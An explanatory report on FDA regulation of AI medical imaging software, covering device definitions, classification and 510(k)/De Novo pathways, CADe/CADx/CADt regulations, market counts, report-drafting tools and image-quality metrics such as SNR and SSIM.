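# FDA Regulation of AI Medical Imaging Software: Pathways, Testing and the Burden on New Entrants

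## What does the FDA regulate when software makes or reads a medical image?

Medical imaging software turns a scanner's signals into pictures, cleans those pictures up, or finds and measures things in them. US law treats most of it as a medical device, and a company may not sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it. Many of these programs now rely on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly neural networks, which are mathematical models trained on large collections of earlier scans. The FDA's requirements for a program depend more on what the company claims it does for patients, and on whether a similar product is already on the market, than on the AI inside it.

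### From raw signal to report

A computed tomography (CT) machine measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through the body from each of many angles, and a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machine detects faint radio signals from hydrogen atoms in a strong magnetic field. Reconstruction software turns these raw measurements into an image by working out which arrangement of tissue would have produced them. Established formulas do this well when there are plenty of clean measurements. Taking fewer measurements shortens an MRI scan or lowers the X-ray dose of a CT scan, but many different images then fit the data about equally well. A neural network selects one using what it has learned from earlier scans. Canon's AiCE and GE HealthCare's Sonic DL, both for MRI, appear in the FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. AI can also be used during the scan itself. HeartFocus,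 also on the list, guides the person scanning the heart with an ultrasound probe.

Enhancement software removes noise from a finished image or sharpens it. DeepFoqus-Accelerate, from Foqus Technologies, does this for MRI. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), written by five FDA staff members in their own names, describes a limit of both reconstruction and enhancement. A network can make an image look better, but it cannot add information about the patient that the scanner did not measure. It may also blur away a real lesion or create what looks like disease where there is none, and the radiologist may be unable to tell from the image.

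Some analysis software only takes measurements, as Rapid Aortic Measurements does for the aorta, the body's main artery. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue, which is called computer-aided triage (CADt). Other programs mark suspicious spots (computer-aided detection, CADe) or judge how likely a finding is to be disease (computer-aided diagnosis, CADx). Therapixel's MammoScreen does both for mammograms, which makes it CADe/x.

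The last step is the radiologist's written report. Generative AI could draft it, but as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, according to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reported much the same that month. The agency is still working out how to assess such devices before and after sale, and on 18 August it issued a discussion paper on the subject (FDA, 2026), with comments due by 19 October. In November, Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its report-drafting software had entered the FDA's programme for promising devices. The designation gives the company closer contact with reviewers but does not permit it to sell the software.

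Any of these functions can be part of a scanner or a separate product that runs on an ordinary computer. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) calls these two forms "software in a medical device" and "software as a medical device", and the agency has authority over both.

### When software is legally a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose disease or other conditions, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA's *Step 1 Software Function Intended Medical Purpose* defines intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, which the agency may infer from what the company says, the product's design, or how the company distributes it. A sharpening filter for holiday photographs is therefore not a device, but the same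 code becomes one when a company sells it to make small fractures easier to see.

Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The text, which govinfo publishes as section 360j(o) of Title 21 of the United States Code, removes five kinds of software function. Four of them are fairly simple:

- administrative support, such as billing and appointments;
- encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, with no link to disease;
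- electronic patient records;
- the transfer, storage, format conversion or display of data from devices, without interpretation.

An archive that does no more than hold scans and pass them on fits the last description. The fifth exclusion covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment, and it comes with four criteria that a function must meet together:

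1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about the patient or in general.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

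For imaging software, the first criterion nearly always decides the matter. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on these criteria, a function that takes in a medical image remains a device. The agency's examples include enhancing an image, taking measurements from it and identifying normal structures in it, so a program need not diagnose anything to be regulated. "Medical image" covers CT, X-ray, ultrasound and MRI, pathology slides, photographs of skin, and even pictures taken for another purpose if software later analyses them for a medical one. A function must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so image-reading software stays regulated however well it explains its results.

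Many products mix regulated and unregulated functions. The FDA cannot regulate an excluded function merely because it is in the same product as a device function, but it can examine how the excluded function affects the device function. It can also bring excluded software for records, data display or decision support back under regulation if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publishes its reasons and takes public comments for at least 30 days.

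### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued an earlier final version of the decision-support guidance in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts. The agency replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new text on 29 January with a minor correction.

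The most practical change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. In 2022 the FDA took the third criterion to require a choice of options, so a program that named a single diagnosis or treatment was a device. The FDA still reads the criterion that way, but it now exercises "enforcement discretion" when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets all the other criteria. The program still counts as a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements. This is weaker protection than an exclusion written by Congress, because guidance binds neither the FDA nor companies and the agency can revise it.

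Lawyers differ somewhat on how significant the updates are. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. "Incremental" is more accurate for companies whose software reads images, because the first criterion still keeps that software under regulation.

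In radiology, the difference may show up in software that helps write the report. One example the FDA gives of enforcement discretion is a program that uses the radiologist's written findings to propose a summary, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, for the radiologist to revise and finalise. If the program also analyses the image to generate the findings or make measurements, the agency's ordinary oversight applies.

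Software that works only from text can still be a device. A program that uses a radiologist's score of a suspected stroke to indicate whether to start a particular drug is a device because it gives a specific directive in an emergency, when a doctor has little time to check the reasoning. The FDA also treats a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram report as a device if the maker does not properly disclose the inputs, the make-up of the test data and the variables that drove each recommendation.

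### Research and a hospital's own tools

The FDA's rules for investigational devices, Part 812 of its regulations, allow a research group to try an unauthorised program on patients' scans but do not allow a company to market it. They largely exempt a study of a non-invasive diagnostic tool if clinicians confirm any diagnosis by an established method. If the output will guide care without that check, the study needs approval from an ethics board and, as a rule, patients' consent. If the risk to patients is significant, the group must also get the FDA's permission before it starts.

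The rules are less certain for hospitals that write their own software. Software can be a device even if it is never sold, so a hospital's own program for detecting bleeding on head CT is as much a device as a commercial one. But the FDA's regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they make devices solely for use in their own practice, and only those who must register have to file the most common kind of application. The exemption clearly fits a radiologist who writes a tool for personal use. It is unclear whether it also covers a large hospital group whose data-science team supplies dozens of sites, and a hospital that shares its tool with other institutions can hardly claim it.

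### Classes, pathways and predicates

The FDA places devices in three classes according to how much control it needs to be reasonably sure that they are safe and effective. Class I devices carry the lowest risk. General controls apply to all three classes and usually require companies to register, list their products, follow quality rules in design and manufacture, and report adverse events and recalls. Class II devices must also meet special controls, such as particular tests or labelling, which the FDA writes into the regulation for each type of device. Class III devices carry the highest risk and normally need premarket approval (PMA), for which the company must show with its own evidence, often from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

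Most radiological imaging devices are in class II, as Delfino and colleagues note, and reach the market through a 510(k), a premarket notification named after a section of the Act. The company tries to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, instead of proving safety and effectiveness from scratch. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology must also be the same or, if different, must perform as well and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

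A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can go through the De Novo pathway. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new class of device that later products can cite as a predicate. Clairity's Allix5, which estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a mammogram, took this route in May 2025. The FDA clears a 510(k), grants a De Novo request and approves a PMA, so "FDA-approved" is the wrong term for nearly all imaging AI, though newspapers and companies often use it.

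A hypothetical start-up has a neural network that removes noise from brain MRI scans of adults. It compares the network with its chosen predicate, a cleared program that does the same job with a conventional mathematical filter.

1. The company compares intended use. Both programs reduce noise in the same images for the same users, so the first condition holds.
2. It compares technology. A trained network is not a fixed filter, so it has to explain the difference.
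3. It considers whether the difference raises a different kind of safety question. The company will argue that the question is the same for both programs, namely whether the processed image still shows the patient's anatomy faithfully. A network can fail in new ways, but the FDA can examine those failures under the same heading.
4. It supplies test results to show that the network performs at least as well as the filter.

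If the FDA agrees, it clears the network, and the next company can use the network as its own predicate. Suppose the start-up also wants to claim that its software points out possible tumours. The filter was never intended for that use, so it can't be the predicate for this claim, however good the noise measurements are. The start-up must find a cleared detection product to use as a predicate or request De Novo classification.

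A change in the wording of a device's indications for use, which state what it is for and in which patients and conditions, can thus alter the whole submission. Many scanners and image-processing programs have very general indications, such as producing cross-sectional images of the whole body. Delfino and colleagues explain that companies support such indications with laboratory tests and overall judgements of image quality, and generally do not report how well doctors perform a specific task with the images. Delfino and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that a clinical study for every possible use would be too burdensome and that the FDA tries to ask the same of similar products. They accept that, as a result, nobody should assume a cleared device with a general indication suits every clinical task. A company that wants to claim more can submit data for a specific task and narrow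 its indications to match.

### How many devices there are

The FDA's public list is a table of individual decisions, and the published totals come from people counting its rows. Mesko found 1,614 entries in September 2026, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology. Cardiovascular devices came second with 154 and neurology third with 76. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a software vendor's guide, gives the same total for the 4 September update and dates the newest decision to 29 June.

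Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, give a more careful count that ends slightly earlier. They downloaded the list on 1 March 2026 and analysed every decision up to the end of 2025. The two counts agree closely on pathways.

| Pathway | Decisions to end of 2025 (Lee and Youn) | List in September 2026 (Mesko) |
|---|---|---|
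| 510(k) | 1,376 (96.2%) | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | 37 (2.6%) | 40 (2.5%) |
| PMA | 17 (1.2%) | 21 (1.3%) |
| Total | 1,430 | 1,614 |

Lee and Youn report that radiology's share of authorisations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025, even though the yearly number of radiology devices kept growing. They could identify the scan type for 629 of the 1,094 radiology entries. CT was the most common with 200, followed by ultrasound with 124 and MRI with 109.

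The FDA warns that its list is incomplete. Staff find devices mainly by searching the public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms, or by checking a device's classification, so they can miss a product whose summary never mentions AI. A device whose summary is not yet public is added only in a later update, and the early December 2025 update covered devices only through the end of September, according to Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*.

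Counts of 2025 authorisations differ partly because of late additions. Lee and Youn counted 331 in March 2026, and by September Mesko had 335. IntuitionLabs also cites an industry count of 295. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives a lower figure of at least 255 because it includes only radiology devices that the FDA cleared by 510(k).

These totals count authorisations, not separate products. A newly authorised version of an older device adds another row, and a row may represent an entire scanner that includes some AI. Philips' EPIQ and Affiniti ultrasound systems appear five times between April and July 2025.

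## Which class and pathway does a given imaging product fall into?

To find its pathway, a company looks for an existing regulation that describes what its product does. Most candidates are in Part 892 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers radiology devices. Each regulation begins with an "identification", a paragraph describing one type of device, then gives its class and any special controls. Under most regulations, the FDA also assigns one or more product codes, which are three-letter labels for narrower groups of devices.

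A product that fits a class II identification normally needs a 510(k). If it fits none, the law puts it in class III by default, even if its risk is low, and the company must seek a PMA or a De Novo grant.

### Scanners, viewers and image processing

CT scanners come under regulation 892.1750. The eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online edition of the rules, identifies a CT scanner as a system that makes cross-sectional images "by computer reconstruction of x-ray transmission data", so reconstruction is part of the legal definition. When a scanner maker sells a neural network that reconstructs images on its own machine, the FDA normally reviews the network as part of the scanner, with an earlier scanner as the predicate. MRI machines have a similar regulation, 892.1000. Both types are in class II, and neither regulation contains a special control about AI.

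The rules for finished images depend on how much the software does to them. A basic viewer that lets the radiologist zoom, adjust the contrast or draw a line to measure a length is at most a class I device under 892.2020 and needs no 510(k). Software that does more advanced processing, such as enhancing an image, outlining an organ, aligning an MRI scan with a CT scan, or taking semi-automated measurements, is in class II under 892.2050 and needs a 510(k). Enhancement software sold separately from a scanner normally falls under 892.2050, as does most software that only measures.

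Until 2021 the FDA called 892.2050 "picture archiving and communications system", after the archives where hospitals keep scans. Its special controls still reflect that origin. They consist of voluntary standards for image files and display test patterns, and don't address whether measurements are accurate or processed images are faithful. The FDA asks about accuracy through its guidance and the comparison with the predicate device.

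The two product codes that matter under this regulation are LLZ, for general image processing, and QIH, for automated processing with AI. The FDA's *Product Classification* database limits QIH to "nonadaptive" algorithms, meaning those that stop learning before the company releases them, so a network that kept learning from each hospital's scans would not qualify. Both codes lead to a 510(k). They differ slightly after sale because, according to the database, manufacturers can report malfunctions in summary form for LLZ devices but not for QIH devices. A newer regulation, 892.2055, covers AI measurement software that comes with a PCCP.

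### Software that points to disease

Four regulations cover software that flags or assesses possible disease, and a fifth covers software that guides the scanner's operator. The table gives their main provisions as of August 2026.

| Type and regulation | Product codes | Permitted output | Main special controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanner, 892.1750 | JAK | Cross-sectional images reconstructed from X-ray measurements | None in the regulation |
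| MRI scanner, 892.1000 | LNH | Images and spectra, and physical values derived from them | None specific to software |
| Image management and processing, 892.2050 | LLZ, QIH | Enhanced images, outlines, 3D views, measurements | Standards for image files and displays |
| CADx, 892.2060 | POK | Information about how suspicious for cancer an identified lesion is | Evidence that readers perform better with the software; standalone test |
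| CADe, 892.2070 | MYN | Marks on areas that may be abnormal | Evidence that readers perform better with the software |
| CADt, 892.2080 | QAS, QFM | A notification that a scan needs prompt review, with no marks on the image | Evidence of effective triage; standalone test |
| CADe/x, 892.2090 | QBS (fractures), QDQ (lesions suspicious for cancer) | Presence, location and characteristics of a finding | Standalone test, including accuracy of location; evidence that readers perform better |
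| Acquisition guidance, 892.2100 | QJU | Feedback that helps the operator get a better image | Evidence of image quality with typical users and patients; a tested training programme; a protocol for judging later changes |

These types differ more than their names suggest. For example, CADe software may not recommend a diagnosis, and CADx software assesses only lesions that someone has already found.

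In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt experienced companies from filing a 510(k) for each new product and restated that it will not treat CADe, CADx and CADe/x as interchangeable. As AuntMinnie reported, the agency argued that the methods for evaluating a detection task differ from those for a diagnostic score on a finding the user has picked out. In a detection test, for instance, a company has to count the lesions the software missed and the false marks it made, but neither count applies if the radiologist chooses the lesion.

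### One mammogram algorithm, six claims

Suppose a company has trained a neural network on several hundred thousand mammograms. The network can outline the dense tissue, locate suspicious areas and score each area or the whole examination. The company could turn it into at least six products.

The most modest version of the software reports what percentage of the breast is dense tissue, which is a measurement, so it falls under 892.2050 with code QIH. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), cites an example from FDA guidance about narrowed arteries. Software that reports the narrowing as a ratio of two vessel diameters is taking a measurement, but software that links the narrowing to the probability of a cardiac event goes beyond measurement. By the same reasoning, the density product would probably no longer fall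 under 892.2050 if it translated the percentage into a patient's chance of having cancer.

The company might prefer to sell an alert that moves a suspicious mammogram up the radiologist's list. This is CADt, under 892.2080, and the likely code is QFM. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for QFM describes software that prioritises scans with suspected lesions but gives no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification. The company would therefore have to hide from the user the map of suspicious areas that the network has already computed. It also could not claim that radiologists may skip the mammograms that the network classifies as normal, because a CADt device may not remove cases from the reading queue. None of the regulations in the table covers that claim, although it could save radiologists more time than any other in this example.

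A product that marks suspicious areas is computer-aided detection (CADe) software. It falls under regulation 892.2070, which explicitly lists mammography, and its product code is MYN. The radiologist still reads the whole examination and uses the marks only as a guide to where to look.

With the CADx version, the radiologist finds a lesion, clicks on it and receives a score for how suspicious it is. This version falls under regulation 892.2060 and product code POK. It may use the same network that drew the marks, but the company now has to show that the score helps radiologists characterise lesions, and good results on finding lesions do not establish that.

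A product that both finds and scores lesions is CADe/x, under 892.2090 with code QDQ. The FDA (2026) cleared DeepHealth's ProstateAI in April under the same regulation and code, which shows that the type extends across organs and kinds of scan. Fracture software falls under the same regulation but has its own code, QBS.

Finally, the company could claim that the software predicts a woman's chance of developing breast cancer in the next five years. Software with that claim falls under regulation 892.8500, code SEZ, which is not in the table. The FDA created it in May 2025 for Clairity's Allix5.

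All six products are now in class II. The wording of the claim therefore affects the device type, and with it the predicate, tests and labelling, but no longer the risk class. As recently as 2016, only the density product would have had an obvious 510(k) route. CADe for mammograms was in class III and needed a PMA, and the FDA had not yet created the device types for the other four.

A company might choose the claim that requires the least evidence and hope that customers use the software for more than that. But the FDA may interpret the intended use differently. The RAPS chapter warns that software that the FDA considers computer-aided detection or diagnosis often needs a clinical performance assessment. If a company submits without one, it may face delays, or the FDA may immediately find the product not substantially equivalent. The chapter recommends asking the FDA beforehand through a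 Q-Submission, the agency's formal procedure for questions and meetings.

### How a new type enters class II

The default to class III dates from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. A type of device that first appeared after that law starts in class III, the highest class, until the FDA reclassifies it, which is why the agency titles its De Novo summaries "Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation".

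A small change can move a product into a new class, as happened with QuantX, a breast MRI program from the Chicago company Quantitative Insights. The FDA cleared a first version in May 2017. FDA records reproduced in *QuantX*, a page by the consultancy Innolitics, list this version under 892.2050 with code LLZ. It outlined a region that the radiologist had selected and reported the region's volume, surface area and how it took up contrast dye. The company submitted no clinical data, only tests of whether the software loaded images, outlined lesions and calculated correctly. The review took 114 days, according to 510k Database's *K170195 QuantX*.

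Two months later the FDA granted a De Novo request for a version that added a comparison with known cases, described in a second record, Innolitics' *QuantX*. An AI algorithm combined the lesion's features into a single number, the QI score. The program used this score to compare the lesion with 652 others whose outcomes were known, and displayed the 45 most similar, coloured to show which were malignant and which were benign. The company stated that the score was not a probability of cancer. Both versions had nearly the same stated purpose, to help radiologists assess and characterise breast abnormalities on MRI, but the second required a new device type because it showed how the lesion compared with known cases.

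It also required a different kind of evidence. Nineteen radiologists read 111 breast MRI cases, 54 of them cancers, first without QuantX and then with it. Their average area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.706 to 0.758. AUC measures how well readers or software separate diseased from healthy cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The improvement was modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and some of it may have come from reading each case a second time. The FDA still considered it enough to create the CADx type.

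Viz.ai's ContaCT did the same for triage in February 2018. It looks for a blocked large artery on CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. The summary in Innolitics' *ContaCT* explains that a limited claim keeps the risk low because a radiologist still reads the scan in the usual way if the software misses a blockage, and a false alarm takes only a little of a specialist's time. This argument holds only if hospital staff do not treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, which is presumably why the regulation makes ordinary care the default for every patient.

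Viz.ai tested the algorithm on 300 earlier scans. The algorithm detected 87.8% of the blockages and raised no alert on 89.6% of the scans without one. In 44 cases that it flagged correctly, the alert went out an average of 7.3 minutes after the scan, compared with 58.7 minutes for the usual notification process. The FDA announced at the time that the grant opened the 510(k) pathway to later triage software. Products such as BriefCase-Triage have since used that pathway.

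CADe reached class II by another route, because the FDA reclassified an existing device type on its own initiative. CADe software for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay had been in class III, while other CADe products were already in class II. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* reported that the agency's 2018 proposal aimed to reduce the burden on companies and get products to patients sooner. According to Mezher (2020), in *FDA Classifies Three Radiology Devices Into Class II*, the agency saw evidence that the two groups had similar safety profiles. The final order, the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), moved the class III group to class II in January 2020 but kept the 510(k) requirement. One commenter asked for a special control on collecting data after sale, and the FDA (2020) responded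 in the order, but the regulation has no such control.

The published regulations can lag years behind these decisions. By law the FDA has 30 days after a De Novo grant to announce the new classification in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The orders for QuantX and ContaCT both came out in January 2020, about two and a half years after the first grant and two years after the second. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), which covers 892.2055, appeared in the Federal Register in June 2026, more than three years after the classification took effect in February 2023. A company that searches only the published regulations could therefore wrongly conclude that its product has no predicate. The letters in which the FDA grants De Novo requests are a better guide to the newest device types.

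### What the first company pays for

A company whose product creates a new class has no earlier device to compare it with, so it must identify the risks, propose controls and persuade the FDA that those controls are sufficient. Clairity's request for Allix5, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5*, is a recent example. The company tested its risk score on 77,511 past mammography examinations from 44,112 women. The AUC was 0.70, above the target of 0.64. The FDA received the request on 6 September 2024 and granted it on 30 May 2025. This took 266 calendar days, compared with the 120 days set by law.

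In return, Clairity could start selling immediately. It received no period of exclusivity, and any competitor may now cite Allix5 as a predicate. Competitors can also see what would convince the reviewers. The grant letter lists the risks that concern the FDA and the control for each one, and the published record includes the size of the study and the target it had to beat.

Companies that follow a De Novo holder into a class don't have to argue over whether the class should exist or what to test, but they must still meet the special controls and pay for the testing. These controls can be demanding. Makers of breast cancer risk software must check how well the score separates women at higher and lower risk and whether the predicted percentages match what later happens. They must repeat those checks across study sites, demographic groups and imaging systems. They must also show that the result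 stays stable when the equipment or the patient's position changes, and monitor performance after sale.

The first company's study can also influence what later companies have to prove. QuantX entered the market with a reader study, and the CADx regulation now requires evidence that the software improves readers' performance. Viz.ai measured time to notification, and the triage regulation gives faster review as its example of effective triage. This may help a first company that already has the right data, at least until competitors collect their own.

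Companies with premarket approval (PMA) can lose more when the FDA reclassifies a whole device type. For example, a company that won a PMA for a mammography CADe product before 2020 later faced competitors that needed only a 510(k).

### Cancer risk scores

DeepHealth's Mammo Risk shows how quickly a competitor can use a new class. *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the company announced the product's 510(k) clearance in November 2026, eighteen months after the Allix5 grant. Mammo Risk estimates the risk of breast cancer over three, four and five years. Its predicate most likely came from the class that Clairity opened.

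Mammo Risk, the follower, may also have the larger market. Allix5 accepts only 2D mammograms from two Hologic systems. Mammo Risk is the first product of its kind for 3D mammography, which more than 90% of US mammography facilities now offer, and it works with machines from several manufacturers.

Before May 2025 such software fitted none of the existing types, because it doesn't mark lesions and there may be none to mark. The boundary between prediction and detection is still less clear than it appears in the regulation. A device of the new type predicts future cancer and is not allowed to detect or diagnose it. But Allix5's intended use covers any woman diagnosed within five years of her mammogram who had no known cancer at screening. Some of these women may already have had a small tumour that the radiologist missed, and a network could give them high scores because it responds to traces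 of that tumour.

The FDA handles this overlap mainly through instructions for use. The radiologist is supposed to look at the Allix5 score only after finishing the interpretation, and the label must warn that the score is not meant to guide the reading of images. The agency still expects the score to affect later care, since the risks listed in the grant letter include unnecessary extra imaging after a falsely high score and missed follow-up after a falsely low one. A radiologist who sees a very high score may well go back to the images despite the label, so the separation between predicting cancer and detecting it depends partly on how radiologists behave.

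### Software that drafts the report

Report-drafting software is harder to place because each existing type covers only part of what it does. Aidoc's First Read, for example, analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary text for the radiologist's report. In June 2026 the company announced that the FDA had given it breakthrough designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). A draft that described an abnormality and suggested a cause would exceed the limits of CADe and give far more information than a triage alert. The draft is also not confined to a lesion that the radiologist has selected.

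CADe/x comes closest, because it covers the presence, location and characteristics of "disease-specific findings" and is not limited to cancer. But a chest X-ray report also records what is absent, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. A radiologist who accepts such a sentence is relying on the software for an explicit negative finding, which tools that only mark abnormalities do not provide. The software can also phrase the same finding in many ways, some of them misleading. De Novo therefore seems the most likely route, although the FDA has not announced one.

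The main obstacle is what the software claims to do, rather than the model inside it. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported that DeepHealth received 510(k) clearance in September 2026 for a chest X-ray product built on a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. First Read also builds on a foundation model and reads chest X-rays, but DeepHealth's product marks suspected abnormalities, a claim that fits an established device type, CADe.

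The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI offers another way to think about such products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes it as a framework with two axes: how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents businesses including device makers, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. A drafting tool is hard to place on the first axis. It has little independence on paper because the radiologist signs the report, but a radiologist who edits two hundred drafts a day may change very little in most of them. The framework is still a proposal and does not replace the classes in Part 892.

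Breakthrough designation does not determine a product's class or pathway either. A company can apply if its device could provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. The device must also meet at least one other criterion, such as using a breakthrough technology or having no authorised alternative. The FDA decides early, based on a reasonable expectation of benefit, so designation is not a finding that the device works. The company gets more frequent discussions with reviewers, involvement of senior FDA staff, a chance to agree on the study design before spending money on the study, and priority review of its application. Designation does not lower the standard for safety and effectiveness or permit sales.

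At least one competitor, Harrison.ai, also received Breakthrough Device Designation after Aidoc did, in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*). If either company obtains a De Novo grant for report drafting, the other can follow with a 510(k).

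## What must be shown for software that reconstructs or enhances images?

Companies that sell reconstruction or enhancement software claim that it removes noise, sharpens the image or allows a shorter scan, usually for many parts of the body. They rarely claim that it finds disease. The FDA bases the evidence it requires on the claim, so it mainly asks whether the images are good enough for general diagnostic use. Companies submit laboratory measurements, sample images and radiologists' ratings, but an image can do well on all of these and still not show a lesion that the patient has.

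### Evidence for general imaging

For scanners with general indications, the FDA's guidance documents call for sample clinical images to show that the system can produce diagnostic-quality images. Delfino and colleagues cite such guidance for MRI, nuclear medicine, ultrasound and digital X-ray equipment. The current MRI guidance is the FDA's *Submission of Premarket Notifications for Magnetic Resonance Diagnostic Devices* (2023). During an earlier revision, the agency asked for sample images for every receiving coil, scanning sequence and protocol in the submission, as well as the body part, scan settings and total scan time, according to FDAnews' *FDA Updates Thinking on MRDD Premarket Submissions*.

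The same approach applies to reconstruction software that comes with a scanner. It usually applies to standalone enhancement software too, because that software's predicate normally has similarly broad indications and similar evidence. If a company wants to name a particular use, the FDA's *Guidance for Industry on General/Specific Intended Use* gives the principles for deciding whether a general indication already covers that use.

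The laboratory measurements use phantoms, objects of known shape and composition that a technician scans in place of a patient. Because the company knows what the phantom contains, it can measure how much noise remains, how fine a detail the image resolves, and whether an object that differs only slightly from its surroundings is still visible. This last measurement, called low-contrast detectability, is the most revealing for noise-removing software, which can easily remove faint detail along with the noise. But a network trained on human anatomy may process plastic rods and discs differently from a liver, so a good phantom result doesn't guarantee a good result in patients.

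### Signal-to-noise ratio, RMSE and SSIM

The simplest measure of image quality is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which divides the average brightness of a region by the random variation within it:

SNR = mean brightness ÷ standard deviation of brightness

*Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) measured the SNR of the liver on CT. With conventional reconstruction, the average brightness was 128.4 on the CT scale and the noise was 11.2, for an SNR of about 11.5. GE's neural network left the brightness almost unchanged at 128.6 but reduced the noise to 7.0, which raised the SNR to about 18.4. A related measure, the contrast-to-noise ratio, uses the difference in brightness between two tissues instead of the brightness of one.

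Neither ratio shows whether small details have survived. If software replaces every two-by-two block of pixels with its average, purely random noise falls by half and the SNR doubles, but a lesion one pixel wide is averaged with the pixels around it and becomes harder to see.

Other metrics compare the processed image with a reference image, such as one from a full-length scan. Root mean squared error (RMSE) summarises the differences between them pixel by pixel. For N pixels with values xᵢ in the processed image and yᵢ in the reference:

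RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²]

A lower RMSE is better. Many researchers convert it to peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which equals 20 log₁₀(highest possible pixel value ÷ RMSE). PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value is better.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images. It checks whether the patches agree in average brightness (μ), in how much the brightness varies (σ), and in the pattern of that variation (the covariance, σ₁₂):

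SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b)] ÷ [(μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b)]

The small constants a and b keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for a whole image is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

Because these scores are averages, a serious error in a few pixels barely affects them. For example, an image of 256 by 256 pixels might contain a 25-pixel lesion that is 50 units brighter than the tissue around it. One reconstruction keeps the lesion but is off by 5 units at every pixel, so its RMSE is 5. Another erases the lesion but is off by only 3 units everywhere else, so it gets a better RMSE of about 3.2.

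A task-based test avoids this problem. Radiologists use the images for a specific task, such as finding every liver lesion. Researchers then compare their answers with a reference standard and count the lesions found and missed.

Companies more often ask radiologists to rate overall quality on a Likert scale, for example from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). These ratings are cheaper to collect, but each radiologist interprets the scale differently, and a high rating doesn't mean the image can answer a particular diagnostic question. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists agreed 70.4% of the time when ranking images against each other but only 25% of the time when scoring them on a Likert scale.

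### A scanner maker and an entrant

Two public 510(k) summaries, GE HealthCare's for AIR Recon DL and Subtle Medical's for SubtleMR, show what companies submit in practice. Both products use neural networks to improve MRI images. Innolitics has copies of the two summaries.

| | AIR Recon DL | SubtleMR |
|---|---|---|
| Company | GE HealthCare, a scanner maker | Subtle Medical, an entrant |
| Clearance | June 2022 | September 2019 |
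| Function | Reconstruction on GE's own scanners | Enhancement of finished images |
| Predicate | GE's SIGNA Premier scanner, which included an earlier version | ZOOM, a conventional noise filter from Zetta Medical Technologies |
| Claims | Less noise and ringing (false lines near sharp edges), better images and shorter scans, for all body parts and ages | Less noise in head, spine, neck and knee images; sharper head images without contrast dye |
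| Phantom tests | SNR, sharpness and low-contrast detectability | None in the summary |
| Patient images | 133 cases, 124 of them with disease or injury | Past clinical scans, number not published |
| Readers | Three radiologists | Number not published |
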